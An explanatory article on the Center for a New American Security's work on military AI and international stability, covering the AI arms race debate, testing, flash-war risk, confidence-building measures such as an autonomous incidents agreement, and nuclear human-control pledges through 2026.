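# The Center for a New American Security on AI and international stability, 2018 to 2026

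## The argument over an AI arms race, 2018 to 2021

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that studies American defense and foreign policy. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz shaped its early work on artificial intelligence (AI). Scharre, a former Army Ranger who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons and is now the center's executive vice president. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote several of the early papers with him. Much of their work is about autonomous systems, which are machines that choose some of their own actions after launch.

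The center launched its AI and Global Security Initiative in July 2017, under Scharre, to study how AI would change conflict and power (Urwitz, 2017). The initiative's program page also lists as topics crisis stability, the security side of AI safety and the prospects for international cooperation. A Task Force on AI and National Security ran from March 2018 until 2023, chaired by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Scharre was its executive director and Horowitz its research director (CNAS, 2018). Early reports included Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), on AI and China's future military power, and a 2018 primer for policymakers by Scharre and Horowitz.

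CNAS itself warned at this stage that "an arms race in AI", run without concern for safety, would harm everyone, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Finally Takes AI Seriously*. Three years later, Scharre argued that no such race existed.

All this work stems from a worry about international stability, a condition in which rival states have little reason to start a war and little chance of getting into one by accident. In 1960 Thomas Schelling described the nuclear version, in which a first strike by either side could not destroy the other's ability to strike back. Two countries that each keep missile submarines hidden at sea come close to that.

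Inadvertent escalation, in the broad sense, is the worsening of a crisis or conflict through accident or misreading, without any leader intending it. For example, an uncrewed patrol boat might ram a foreign warship in the South China Sea, leaving the other government unable to tell whether anyone ordered it. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) use the term only when a state acts deliberately but does not know it is crossing a rival's red line, so they would call the collision accidental.

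In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. The weapons increased soldiers' suffering on both sides, and neither army gained much from them.

### Why Scharre rejects the term

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (*Texas National Security Review*), Scharre (2021) starts by arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity, rather than a weapon, and that its largest effect on national power may come through civilian productivity. Countries may well be racing to adopt AI across their economies, but an arms race is something more specific.

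Scharre cites Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of arms races as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of at least two countries. The growth must come from military competition, not domestic causes. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength, and their foreign and defense policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, but Scharre finds that most of their definitions include a rapid, abnormal rise. He gives the Anglo-German naval race before 1914 and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union as classic cases.

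The United States and China arguably satisfy the conditions about strength and entangled policy, but the label "arms race" fails on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of a budget above $700 billion. Including private investment would make the sum much larger, but most of that money does not go into weapons.

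Wallace's threshold concerns growth in total military spending, while the 0.7 percent figure is a share in a single year, and a small item can grow very fast. The share still indirectly supports the argument, because if the Pentagon had doubled its AI research spending in one year, the whole defense budget would have grown by only 0.7 percent as a result. Since Wallace requires abnormal growth in two countries at once, a low American figure is enough to reject the "arms race" label without a Chinese figure.

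Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation much better than "arms race" does. He advises governments to avoid talk of an arms race because it may lead a rival to hurry.

### A race to the bottom on safety

A government that expects its rival to field AI weapons soon may shorten test and evaluation (T&E), the trials a military uses to check that a system works as intended before and after it enters service. Machine learning makes shortening T&E more dangerous because it can fail in ways that older testing methods do not catch. A 2019 RAND Corporation study, which Scharre cites, found the Pentagon's testing procedures "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

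His main precedent is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Government investigators found that schedule pressure led the program to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a descending rotor sinks into its own turbulent air and loses lift. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. A military program can move slowly overall and still rush some steps. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from initial concept to operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Militaries also tolerate accidents to a degree few civilian organizations would. Accidents caused nearly a third of US service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020.

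The Osprey is good evidence that deadlines can squeeze out testing, but weaker evidence that fear of a foreign rival can, because the program manager blamed a funding deadline. More recent statements by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth come closer to the mechanism Scharre had in mind. When he ordered AI into a variety of military systems, Hegseth called military AI "a race" and said, as quoted by Lawfare, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the fit between what people want and what an AI system does). In October 2026 he told a Pentagon panel, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away," according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. The head of the department is now publicly giving the reasoning that Scharre feared, though neither remark identifies a test that the Pentagon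 has dropped.

Scharre first recommends better testing and evaluation at home, and more openness about it. He also favors costly signals, such as funding safety research, and the confidence-building measures that he and Horowitz set out in a January 2021 report.

### A race in speed

Scharre also worries that automation will make combat too fast for people to follow. In 2016 Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. Each side automates a little more to keep up, neither gains a lasting edge, and eventually people can no longer follow events. Some Chinese scholars call that point a battlefield singularity. The American term, hyperwar, comes from a 2017 article by John Allen and Amir Husain, whose company SparkCognition was a partner in the CNAS task force.

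A small part of warfare already runs at machine speed. Warships have air defenses with an automatic mode for missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle. Scharre fears that this kind of combat will spread until military forces act faster than the political leaders commanding them can decide. Those leaders would then struggle to limit or end a war.

A "flash war" between opposing drone swarms would resemble a flash crash in financial markets. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell in milliseconds. When one program sells, others sell in response to the falling price, and the price can collapse before human traders understand what is happening. On May 6, 2010, American shares plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. No firm wanted that crash, but each had a sensible reason to use fast software, because slow traders lose money to faster ones. In a flash war, one swarm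 reacts to a movement, the other reacts in turn, and the exchange escalates beyond what either government intended.

The analogy with financial markets does not extend to the remedies. Financial regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly, and they can force every firm to accept them. No authority can impose a pause on warring governments, so they would have to agree on one themselves. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterward, as they did in 2010, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

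Scharre does accept an "arms race in speed", in the looser sense biologists use for predators and prey that evolve better claws and better armor with no net gain to either. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the term means. He believes that competition over speed is spiraling but denies that this has produced a spiral in spending.

In December 2025 he restated the problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast. "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" he asked, and said there was no good way to call a timeout. He was more specific about timing than in 2021, saying that small tactical swarms might arrive in 15 to 20 years and something like hyperwar in 30 or 40. It could come much sooner in cyberspace, which is machines' native environment. Because of physical limits, a missile exchange would still take hours and a ground invasion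 days or weeks.

Scharre also proposed a circuit breaker that needs no regulator. Each military would limit its own autonomous weapons so that, past a certain point, they could not continue until a human acted. A state could do this alone, but it would still face Work's question, since a force that waits for a human may lose to one that does not. Scharre conceded in the same interview that history has no real examples of accidental wars. He expects drone incidents to add friction to a crisis, but doubts that they would cause a full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse.

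Lost time matters most with nuclear weapons, and CNAS's work on AI and nuclear weapons begins with the 2019 paper by Horowitz and colleagues. Its central claim is that a state that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike will accept riskier automation than a state that trusts its deterrent. AI in conventional forces could deepen that doubt by making hidden launchers and submarines easier to find, or merely by seeming to. The paper also argues that well-designed automation could give leaders more time to decide. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, draws on it for both sides of the debate, noting that AI can sift early-warning data quickly but has very little data from real nuclear war to learn from.

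### Whether the label fits in 2026

The popular case for calling AI competition an "arms race" used to be weak. In a 2019 debate, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". The evidence reported by Foreign Policy (2019) was China's data and research investment, which are signs of a technology competition rather than an arms race. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that much of that competition is between companies that are not building weapons.

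The Pentagon's budget is now much better evidence of an arms race. In April 2026 the department requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, an increase of 42 percent over the current year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is far above the top of Wallace's range. The request included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and contested logistics, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), compared with $13.4 billion sought for autonomous systems a year earlier. MeriTalk lists another $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. If the two sums do not overlap, they make up about 7.5 percent of the request, compared with Scharre's 2021 figure of 0.7 percent, which was based on a narrower count.

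His reply has been that the Pentagon spends little on AI. He said in an earlier interview with the Carnegie Council, and again in December 2025, that AI gets about 1 percent of the US military budget, which is "not even a priority". He prefers the term "adoption competition". He argues that a lead of six to twelve months for American laboratories means little if the American military is five or ten years behind the frontier. But he made both statements before the April request, and the 1 percent figure is no longer enough to settle the argument.

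Parts of the reply still hold, because Congress may not fund the whole request. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion of it to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Drones and AI are among the priorities it sought to fund this way (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Lackey (2026), whose employer sells AI planning software to the military, wrote in July in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that top Republican appropriators had voiced doubts about the plan. Senators have since moved nearly $69 billion of the money into their regular defense bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Without any reconciliation money, the remaining $1.15 trillion would be about 9 percent above this year's total before inflation, just under Wallace's threshold, although officials put the rise in the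 department's general funding at 22.6 percent.

Little of the $53.6 billion for drones is clearly for AI. In Oliverio's breakdown, $4.5 billion goes to "collaborative autonomy", and most of the rest goes to buying uncrewed systems, countering them and supplying forces under attack.

Wallace's condition about causes is the hardest one to meet. Pentagon officials justified the drone funding by pointing to Ukraine, and the war with Iran that began in February 2026 has added further costs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats alongside China. All of these figures are also for the United States alone. An arms race would require an abnormal rise in Chinese spending at the same time, and some reason to think that each country's spending was driving the other's.

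Scharre's claim that military AI spending is "nowhere near large enough" to count as an arms race is now a poor description of the spending Washington requests. It holds up better as a claim about a two-sided spiral, which nobody has yet demonstrated. The security dilemma describes the situation better than it did in 2021. Hegseth expects hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in the years after. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December on the new command that Hegseth has proposed. Chinese planners have reason to respond to these plans, whatever their share of the American budget.

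## The January 2021 report on confidence-building measures

*AI and International Stability*, by Horowitz and Scharre, was published by CNAS on January 12, 2021, and describes thirteen confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military AI. A CBM is a step, such as notification, transparency or an agreed rule of conduct, that states take to lower the risk of unintended war without giving up weapons. Horowitz and Scharre called their list "preliminary concepts" for research and discussion, and said they were not advocating any particular measure. They discuss the drawbacks of each measure as well as its advantages, so many of the best objections come from the report itself.

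### How machines could cause a conflict nobody ordered

The report covers hyperwar and the race to the bottom on safety, but much of it concerns a single machine malfunctioning, or appearing to, during a standoff.

A machine learning system learns from examples, so it can do well on cases that resemble them and then fail badly when conditions change. A self-driving car may be safer than a human driver on some roads, then kill someone in a situation a person would have handled easily. Militaries have few examples of the events that matter most to them, especially nuclear attack.

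A system can also work exactly as its designers intended and still make a crisis worse. A government can tell a ship's captain to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and trust the captain to work out what that means when a fishing boat drifts across the line. Software follows rules written earlier, so leaders who use it in a crisis commit themselves in advance to responses they might not choose at the time. *AI and International Stability: Risks and Confidence-Building Measures* said in 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. That claim is out of date, because language models now handle such instructions far better. Militaries still face the harder problem that they cannot test how a system will interpret an order in a situation nobody foresaw.

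Autonomy is especially useful when communications fail, because an autonomous vehicle can continue its mission. But without communications, its owner may be unable to call it back after leaders agree to a ceasefire. The report compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which two armies fought because they had not yet heard that negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

Governments already have to guess whether a rival's human crews are following orders, since crews sometimes exceed them. With a machine, like the patrol boat in the earlier example, it is also possible that no person meant the act. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) summarizes press accounts of US Navy tests in which software faults made drone boats collide and capsized a support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Those boats were all on the same side,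 so nobody had to wonder about intent.

Early warning carries a different danger, automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgment. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that an alarm of an American nuclear attack was false. An officer using a more impressive system whose reasoning nobody could inspect might have passed the alarm on. Horowitz and Scharre still see value in using AI to track an adversary's behavior, provided its users learn its limits.

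### Where confidence-building measures come from

The report takes four types of CBM from a 1997 book by Marie-France Desjardins. States can share information, for example through a hotline. They can admit inspectors or observers, agree on "rules of the road" for forces that meet, or limit the readiness and operations of their forces. None of the report's thirteen AI measures depends on inspectors.

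*AI and International Stability: Risks and Confidence-Building Measures* defines arms control as agreeing to forgo certain weapons, features of weapons or uses of them. It leaves arms control outside its scope without ruling it out. The boundary is less clear than the report suggests, because one of its nuclear proposals asks states to forgo a type of launch platform, which meets its own definition of arms control.

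The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments accepted that war might come, but wanted any war to result from a decision rather than a misunderstanding. The danger at sea was more routine, with ships bumping one another and aircraft making threatening passes in the late 1960s. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in 1972.

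The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either navy, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. It barred captains from simulating attacks on the other side's ships or shining lights at their bridges, and required them to use recognized international signals when maneuvering nearby. Each side was to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two navies exchanged complaints through naval attachés and met every year to review them. Twelve NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

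John Lehman, then the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations had also improved for much of that period, so the agreement may not be the only cause. The events of 1983 are better evidence that it helped, because relations were terrible then. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet Navy harassed American and Japanese ships working on the recovery. The historian David Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the US Navy protested through the agreement's procedure and the harassment stopped.

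The annual meeting was useful for a similar reason. In 1980, soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials alleged a series of violations in the Barents Sea and considered postponing that year's meeting. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow. Soviet warships still shouldered American ones later in the decade. Thomas Shugart, an adjunct fellow at the center, concludes in its *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe but did not end them.

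A few months before the 2021 report, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) warned in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that Cold War confidence-building measures were unlikely to succeed today unless states adapted them. They still favored trying, because states without combat experience of a new technology cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of war, and dialogue might help them learn sooner.

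### The thirteen measures

| Group | Measure | Purpose | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Promoting norms | Show that a state takes AI's risks seriously | Rings hollow if the state behaves otherwise |
| Broad | Unofficial expert dialogues | Build understanding at little risk | Commit governments to nothing |
| Broad | Military-to-military talks | Let forces question each other in private | Hardest to hold when trust is lowest |
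| Broad | Code of conduct | Put shared principles in writing | Talks may stall or split into rival forums |
| Limits of AI | Public signaling on T&E | Strengthen officials who want careful testing | Practice may not match the words |
| Limits of AI | Transparency about T&E | Show others how a military tests its AI | Helps rivals test better |
| Limits of AI | International T&E standards | Give states a common benchmark | Nobody can enforce or verify them |
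| Limits of AI | Shared civilian safety research | Build scientific cooperation | Findings may improve rivals' weapons |
| Limits of AI | Autonomous incidents agreement | Make machines predictable when forces meet | States may gain by breaking the rules |
| Limits of AI | Marking autonomous systems | Show how autonomous a vehicle is | Signals can deceive or confuse |
| Limits of AI | Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems away from flashpoints | Accepting a ban may seem to weaken a territorial claim |
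| Nuclear | Human control of launch | Stop a malfunction from starting a nuclear war | Gives up automatic retaliation |
| Nuclear | No uncrewed launch platforms | Keep people aboard nuclear-armed craft | Some states may want such craft for a second strike |

The broad measures are mostly ways to start a conversation. The Pentagon had already adopted five AI principles in early 2020, one of which calls for the ability to switch off deployed systems that show unintended behavior. An official who wants more money for testing can cite such a principle, though the principle does not itself test any system. Military talks would let one navy ask another what its drone is likely to do near a ship, without either having to look tough in public.

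Unofficial talks with Chinese experts were already under way. Scharre described them at an online panel in March 2021, recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). He said Chinese specialists showed less interest than Americans in law and ethics but were deeply concerned about keeping human control. Helen Toner, then director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, told the same panel about a 2018 conference at a Chinese military university where two or three of the many presentations touched on stability.

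The proposal on testing follows the American approach to the legal review of new weapons. The United States urges other countries to hold such reviews but does not release its own reviews of particular weapons. It could likewise publish how it tests AI without revealing what a given system can do. The precedent for shared civilian research is the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, a joint American and Soviet spaceflight.

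Horowitz and Scharre accept that a rival that learns to test well will end up with better weapons, and suggest that states describe their testing procedures but withhold technical detail. They leave open whether a reliable enemy weapon is worse than an accident-prone one. Toner offered a Cold War example in favor of sharing. She said the United States gave the Soviets the technology for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. The example slightly overstates the case for sharing, because these links do not make a warhead more accurate, while good testing improves the whole weapon. Sharing makes most sense for failures that threaten both sides, such as a drone that cannot recognize an airliner.

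Toner also called it an "open secret" that machine learning systems good at recommending films were terrible in settings where mistakes mattered, and asked why Washington did not admit this more publicly. Horowitz replied that the Pentagon understood the problem better than outsiders thought, and that its caution showed in what it had not deployed. His answer was reasonable in 2021, but it is less reassuring now that Hegseth is asking which rules he can waive.

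Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wanted to make more use of the legal reviews that many states must already conduct under Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. She worried that a system that keeps learning may change on the battlefield after reviewers approve it.

### An incidents agreement for machines

The most developed proposal in the report is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would adapt the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous systems. The report also draws on prize law, the rules that once governed warships and privateers in wartime. Captains far from home acted alone, so states agreed in advance which ships they could attack, how they had to identify themselves and how they had to treat captured crews. An autonomous vessel that has lost contact with its owner is in much the same position.

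Arms control for autonomous weapons faces a major obstacle because states cannot read the software in a rival's weapons from the outside. An incidents agreement avoids this problem by regulating what an autonomous boat does, such as how close it comes to another vessel and whether it gives way, which a rival can record with radar and cameras. States might also give notice before deploying autonomous systems in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but the authors think it would need to be in writing.

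Ideally the rules would be self-enforcing, meaning that a state would hurt itself by breaking them. An army that kills soldiers who surrender, for example, gives enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the death. For autonomous weapons, the report suggests a "shoot-second posture", in which a system never fires first but fires back if attacked. If every state adopted this posture, no autonomous system would start an exchange of fire. A state could announce the posture on its own, much as a driver might announce that he will keep to the right and advise others to do the same.

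The driving comparison holds only while neither side wants a fight. A navy may gain a great deal by firing first, whereas no driver gains by switching to the left. Shugart notes in his study for CNAS that the side that attacks effectively first tends to win in missile-age naval warfare. He also lists a system's rules for returning fire among the things that outsiders cannot readily verify, so rivals would have to trust the promise. And if a boat mistook a flare for gunfire, it would fire, and a second boat with the same posture would then fire back. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge in a note that delegating self-defense to a machine raises dangers that delegating it to a captain does not.

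Two invented states, Arda and Belmar, claim the same reef, and each keeps an armed uncrewed patrol boat there. Jamming has cut both boats off from shore. Belmar's boat has instructions to identify every contact, so it closes to 150 meters. Arda's boat, whose software classifies a fast approach at that range as an attack, sinks it. Arda's government, with its link down, does not yet know that its boat fired. Belmar's leaders cannot tell whether Arda's government ordered the shot, and they send a frigate with a crew of 150.

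Suppose the two states have an agreement that requires notice of deployments, keeps uncrewed vessels at least 1,000 meters apart, and forbids either side to fire first. Belmar's engineers have programmed in the limit, so its boat identifies Arda's from a kilometer away and leaves. If a fault takes it closer, Arda's boat records the breach, broadcasts a warning and moves off. An Ardan officer calls the hotline, Belmar admits the fault, and the two navies discuss it at their next annual meeting. But if Belmar sent the boat in deliberately, to push Arda off the reef, Arda can only complain and present its recording. Its boat has also given up its position, and that risk might have kept Arda from accepting the rule in the first place.

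Such encounters are more likely now than they were in 2021. Almost half of the uncrewed maritime systems reviewed in UNIDIR's *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025) can carry weapons, and incidents involving such systems have increased notably since 2023. Baker (2025) judges that maritime law alone is unlikely to consistently deter the use of these vessels for coercion short of open fighting.

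Older agreements also have gaps. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped pay for the center's later work on the idea, writes in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* that a 2014 US-China memorandum seems to exclude uncrewed vessels from its definition of military vessels. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. New wording could close the gap, though Shugart doubts that any CBM would have prevented the collision.

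Two further measures would support an incidents agreement. States could mark autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or radio broadcasts. Such markings are easy to fake, unlike the signal a fighter pilot sends by tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. Even markings made in good faith may mislead, since many systems switch between modes, and operators have sometimes misunderstood their own equipment. States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarized zone or an airliner route. This would work best where they already agree that a dispute exists and have procedures for keeping their forces apart.

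### Why states might break the rules

The most worrying precedent in the report is the submarine. Prize law required a warship to provide for a merchant crew's safety before sinking their ship. A submarine could do that only by surfacing, which left it open to attack. During the First World War, the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz and Scharre don't argue against this precedent and treat it as a warning about incentives. Rules for uncrewed vessels may hold up somewhat better, because a navy that loses one by holding its fire loses no sailors, but the lack of a crew also makes these vessels tempting targets.

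A code of conduct might bind democracies more than their rivals, since democracies often have rigorous internal procedures for complying with agreements they sign. A government that cut back its military AI because it trusted the code would be vulnerable if others cheated. The report proposes keeping the code informal so that no government gives up a capability because of it. This limits the damage from cheating, but only because the code requires very little.

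Confidence-building measures have had mixed results in Asia recently. China and India already had several border agreements when their troops fought deadly clashes in 2020. The authors argue that the agreements probably reduced the death toll, because both sides generally avoided firearms. Shugart accepts that they may have saved lives, but reports that cooperation has continued to break down and that some Indians now regard the agreements as nearly meaningless.

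The United States and China signed maritime safety agreements in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters continued. Horowitz and Scharre answer that the agreements at least show some willingness to cooperate, and they cite a Chinese colonel, Zhou Bo, who in 2020 called for CBMs on military AI modeled on the 1972 accord. This is their weakest reply, because one officer's article is little evidence of what Beijing would sign or obey. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an essay opposed to copying the Soviet model, gives a reason for doubt. Washington and Moscow both wanted free navigation, whereas the United States and China interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways, so a rule about how ships pass each other would not settle whether one of them has a right to be there.

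### The nuclear measures

The report's nuclear proposals would require less change than the incidents agreement. Nuclear powers would promise to have a human make every launch decision. That would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one, Perimeter, which left the final decision to a relatively junior officer. A dead hand can also be stabilizing, because leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait when a warning is ambiguous. The report concedes that a ban could therefore increase the pressure to strike first. It expects cheating to do the other signatories little harm, because most states would sign only if the promise matched what they already did. By the same reasoning, the promise would change few states' behavior.

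The other proposal would ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, bombers and other craft that are meant to return. It would not cover missiles. A crew provides a physical check if software fails or someone hacks the communications link. To the authors' knowledge, no state had deployed such a craft as of 2021, which might make a ban easier to agree on. However, Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed undersea drone.

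The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, took a similar position in March 2021. Its first recommendation on autonomous weapons was for the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Horowitz and Scharre had both consulted for the commission. At the CNAS panel that week, Toner called the idea "a complete no brainer" and compared it to President Nixon's unilateral decision to give up offensive biological weapons.

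Vignard thought binding UN rules on autonomous weapons were unlikely. During the pandemic, some states had refused even to join a partly online meeting. She preferred public declarations that put pressure on others to follow, and she opposed waiting until the declarations could be verified, which might take years. Horowitz pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system either. He regretted that and thought it might have made violations more likely, but he still valued the norm the treaty had created.

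Scharre treated a public, nonbinding statement that machines should not make nuclear launch decisions as a minimum test. If rival powers could not agree to say that, he did not know how they would agree on anything harder.

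## Military AI norms and talks with China, 2021 to 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed what the White House called "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which passed Scharre's minimum test. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler wrote in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that this took a year of "grinding diplomacy". Human control over nuclear use is the idea from the 2021 report that rival governments have most clearly adopted.

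The Lima statement covers less than American policy does. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, which includes early warning as well as launch. A leader could order a strike because of a machine's false alarm without violating the Lima statement.

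The NSCAI had also recommended such a pledge in 2021, and the United States, Britain and France made one jointly in a July 2022 paper for a nuclear treaty conference. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to do the same, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) lists China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions.

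Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2021 report, ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office from 2022 to 2024 as a deputy assistant secretary of defense responsible for force development and new capabilities. Because he worked on these questions in government, it is plausible that the report had influence, but this does not show that it caused any particular decision.

### The weapons directive and the Political Declaration

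In January 2023 the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and Horowitz explained the changes to the press. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review certain new systems before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

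The revision added the department's 2020 AI principles and a working group to support the reviews. But most of what the directive shares with the 2021 report was already in the 2012 version, which Scharre's team wrote: the standard of human judgment, the two reviews and the requirement for realistic testing.

CNAS is more likely to have influenced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023 and revised that November. The declaration asks states to review military AI for compliance with international law and to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. It also asks them to train personnel to resist automation bias, test systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. It is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

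The February version also included a call for states to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. The November version omitted it, so the nuclear pledge was pursued separately, first through Dean's appeal and then at the Lima meeting.

Horowitz counts the Declaration as an existing confidence-building measure and says sixty countries have endorsed it. In May 2026, CNAS gave a lower figure of 54 countries besides the United States. Neither China nor Russia was on the State Department's list of endorsing countries in late 2024. That is a serious gap, because such measures matter most between states that might fight each other.

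An early CNAS commentary, *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, warned that without significant American effort the Declaration "could easily die on the vine". Another piece on CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* page urged the United States and China to move past separate statements and develop shared measures. In November 2025, three CNAS experts complained in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, published by Breaking Defense, that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had largely sidestepped military norms. Trump could still "refresh" the Declaration, as Stokes and Remler put it, but Washington now promotes it much less.

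The incidents agreement, the most developed proposal of 2021, has fared worst. Horowitz was still presenting it in 2026 as something governments might negotiate.

### AI and three nuclear powers

CNAS returned to nuclear risk in February 2025 with *Averting AI Armageddon*, by Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker. Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief until 2023. The report starts from the premise that China's buildup has turned a nuclear balance between two powers into a more volatile one among three. For example, an American sensor network meant to find Chinese submarines could also alarm Russia.

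The report describes three ways AI could lead to nuclear danger. One is through its use in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train early-warning AI on simulated attacks, which raises the risk of a hidden flaw.

AI might also destabilize the nuclear balance by exposing hidden launchers and submarines, as the center's 2019 paper had warned. Horowitz doubts that this is close. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once and get the locations to its weapons before the launchers moved. Undersea drones face limits on battery power and communications that better software cannot remove.

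The last route is entanglement, in which AI systems used by conventional forces create nuclear risks. Some command networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an AI-guided strike in a conventional war could accidentally blind the other side's nuclear forces.

According to the report, how dangerous any of these becomes depends on the role of humans, whether an AI system is a single point of failure, and whether AI favors attack or defense. A program that sorts satellite images is fairly safe when analysts have other sources, but it would be far more dangerous if it alone determined whether a radar echo triggered a launch alert.

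The most useful of its eight recommendations is to develop criteria for "exactly how and when" to keep humans in the loop on nuclear processes, because the Lima statement leaves that open. The report also recommends including AI in reviews of the American arsenal, promoting norms for the safe use of AI, and adding AI to talks on strategic risks. It calls on Washington to consult allies that rely on American nuclear protection, and to pursue crisis mechanisms with both Beijing and Moscow despite the obstacles. The recommendation to invest in AI for cyber and space is harder to reconcile with the others. The aim is resilience, so that attackers gain less from targeting American networks, but rivals may find it hard to tell a tool for defending networks from one for breaking into them.

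### Testing and agents at home

The Declaration calls for rigorous testing but leaves each military to work out how to do it. In *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025), which addresses the practical problems, Josh Wallin recommends that the Pentagon identify the systems that need extra scrutiny by the traits that make them hard to test, rather than by a broad definition of AI that would also cover old, well-understood software. Wallin also recommends that contracts require vendors to disclose which components use techniques with these traits, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI", and that officials who write principles define words like "equitability" in terms a tester can measure.

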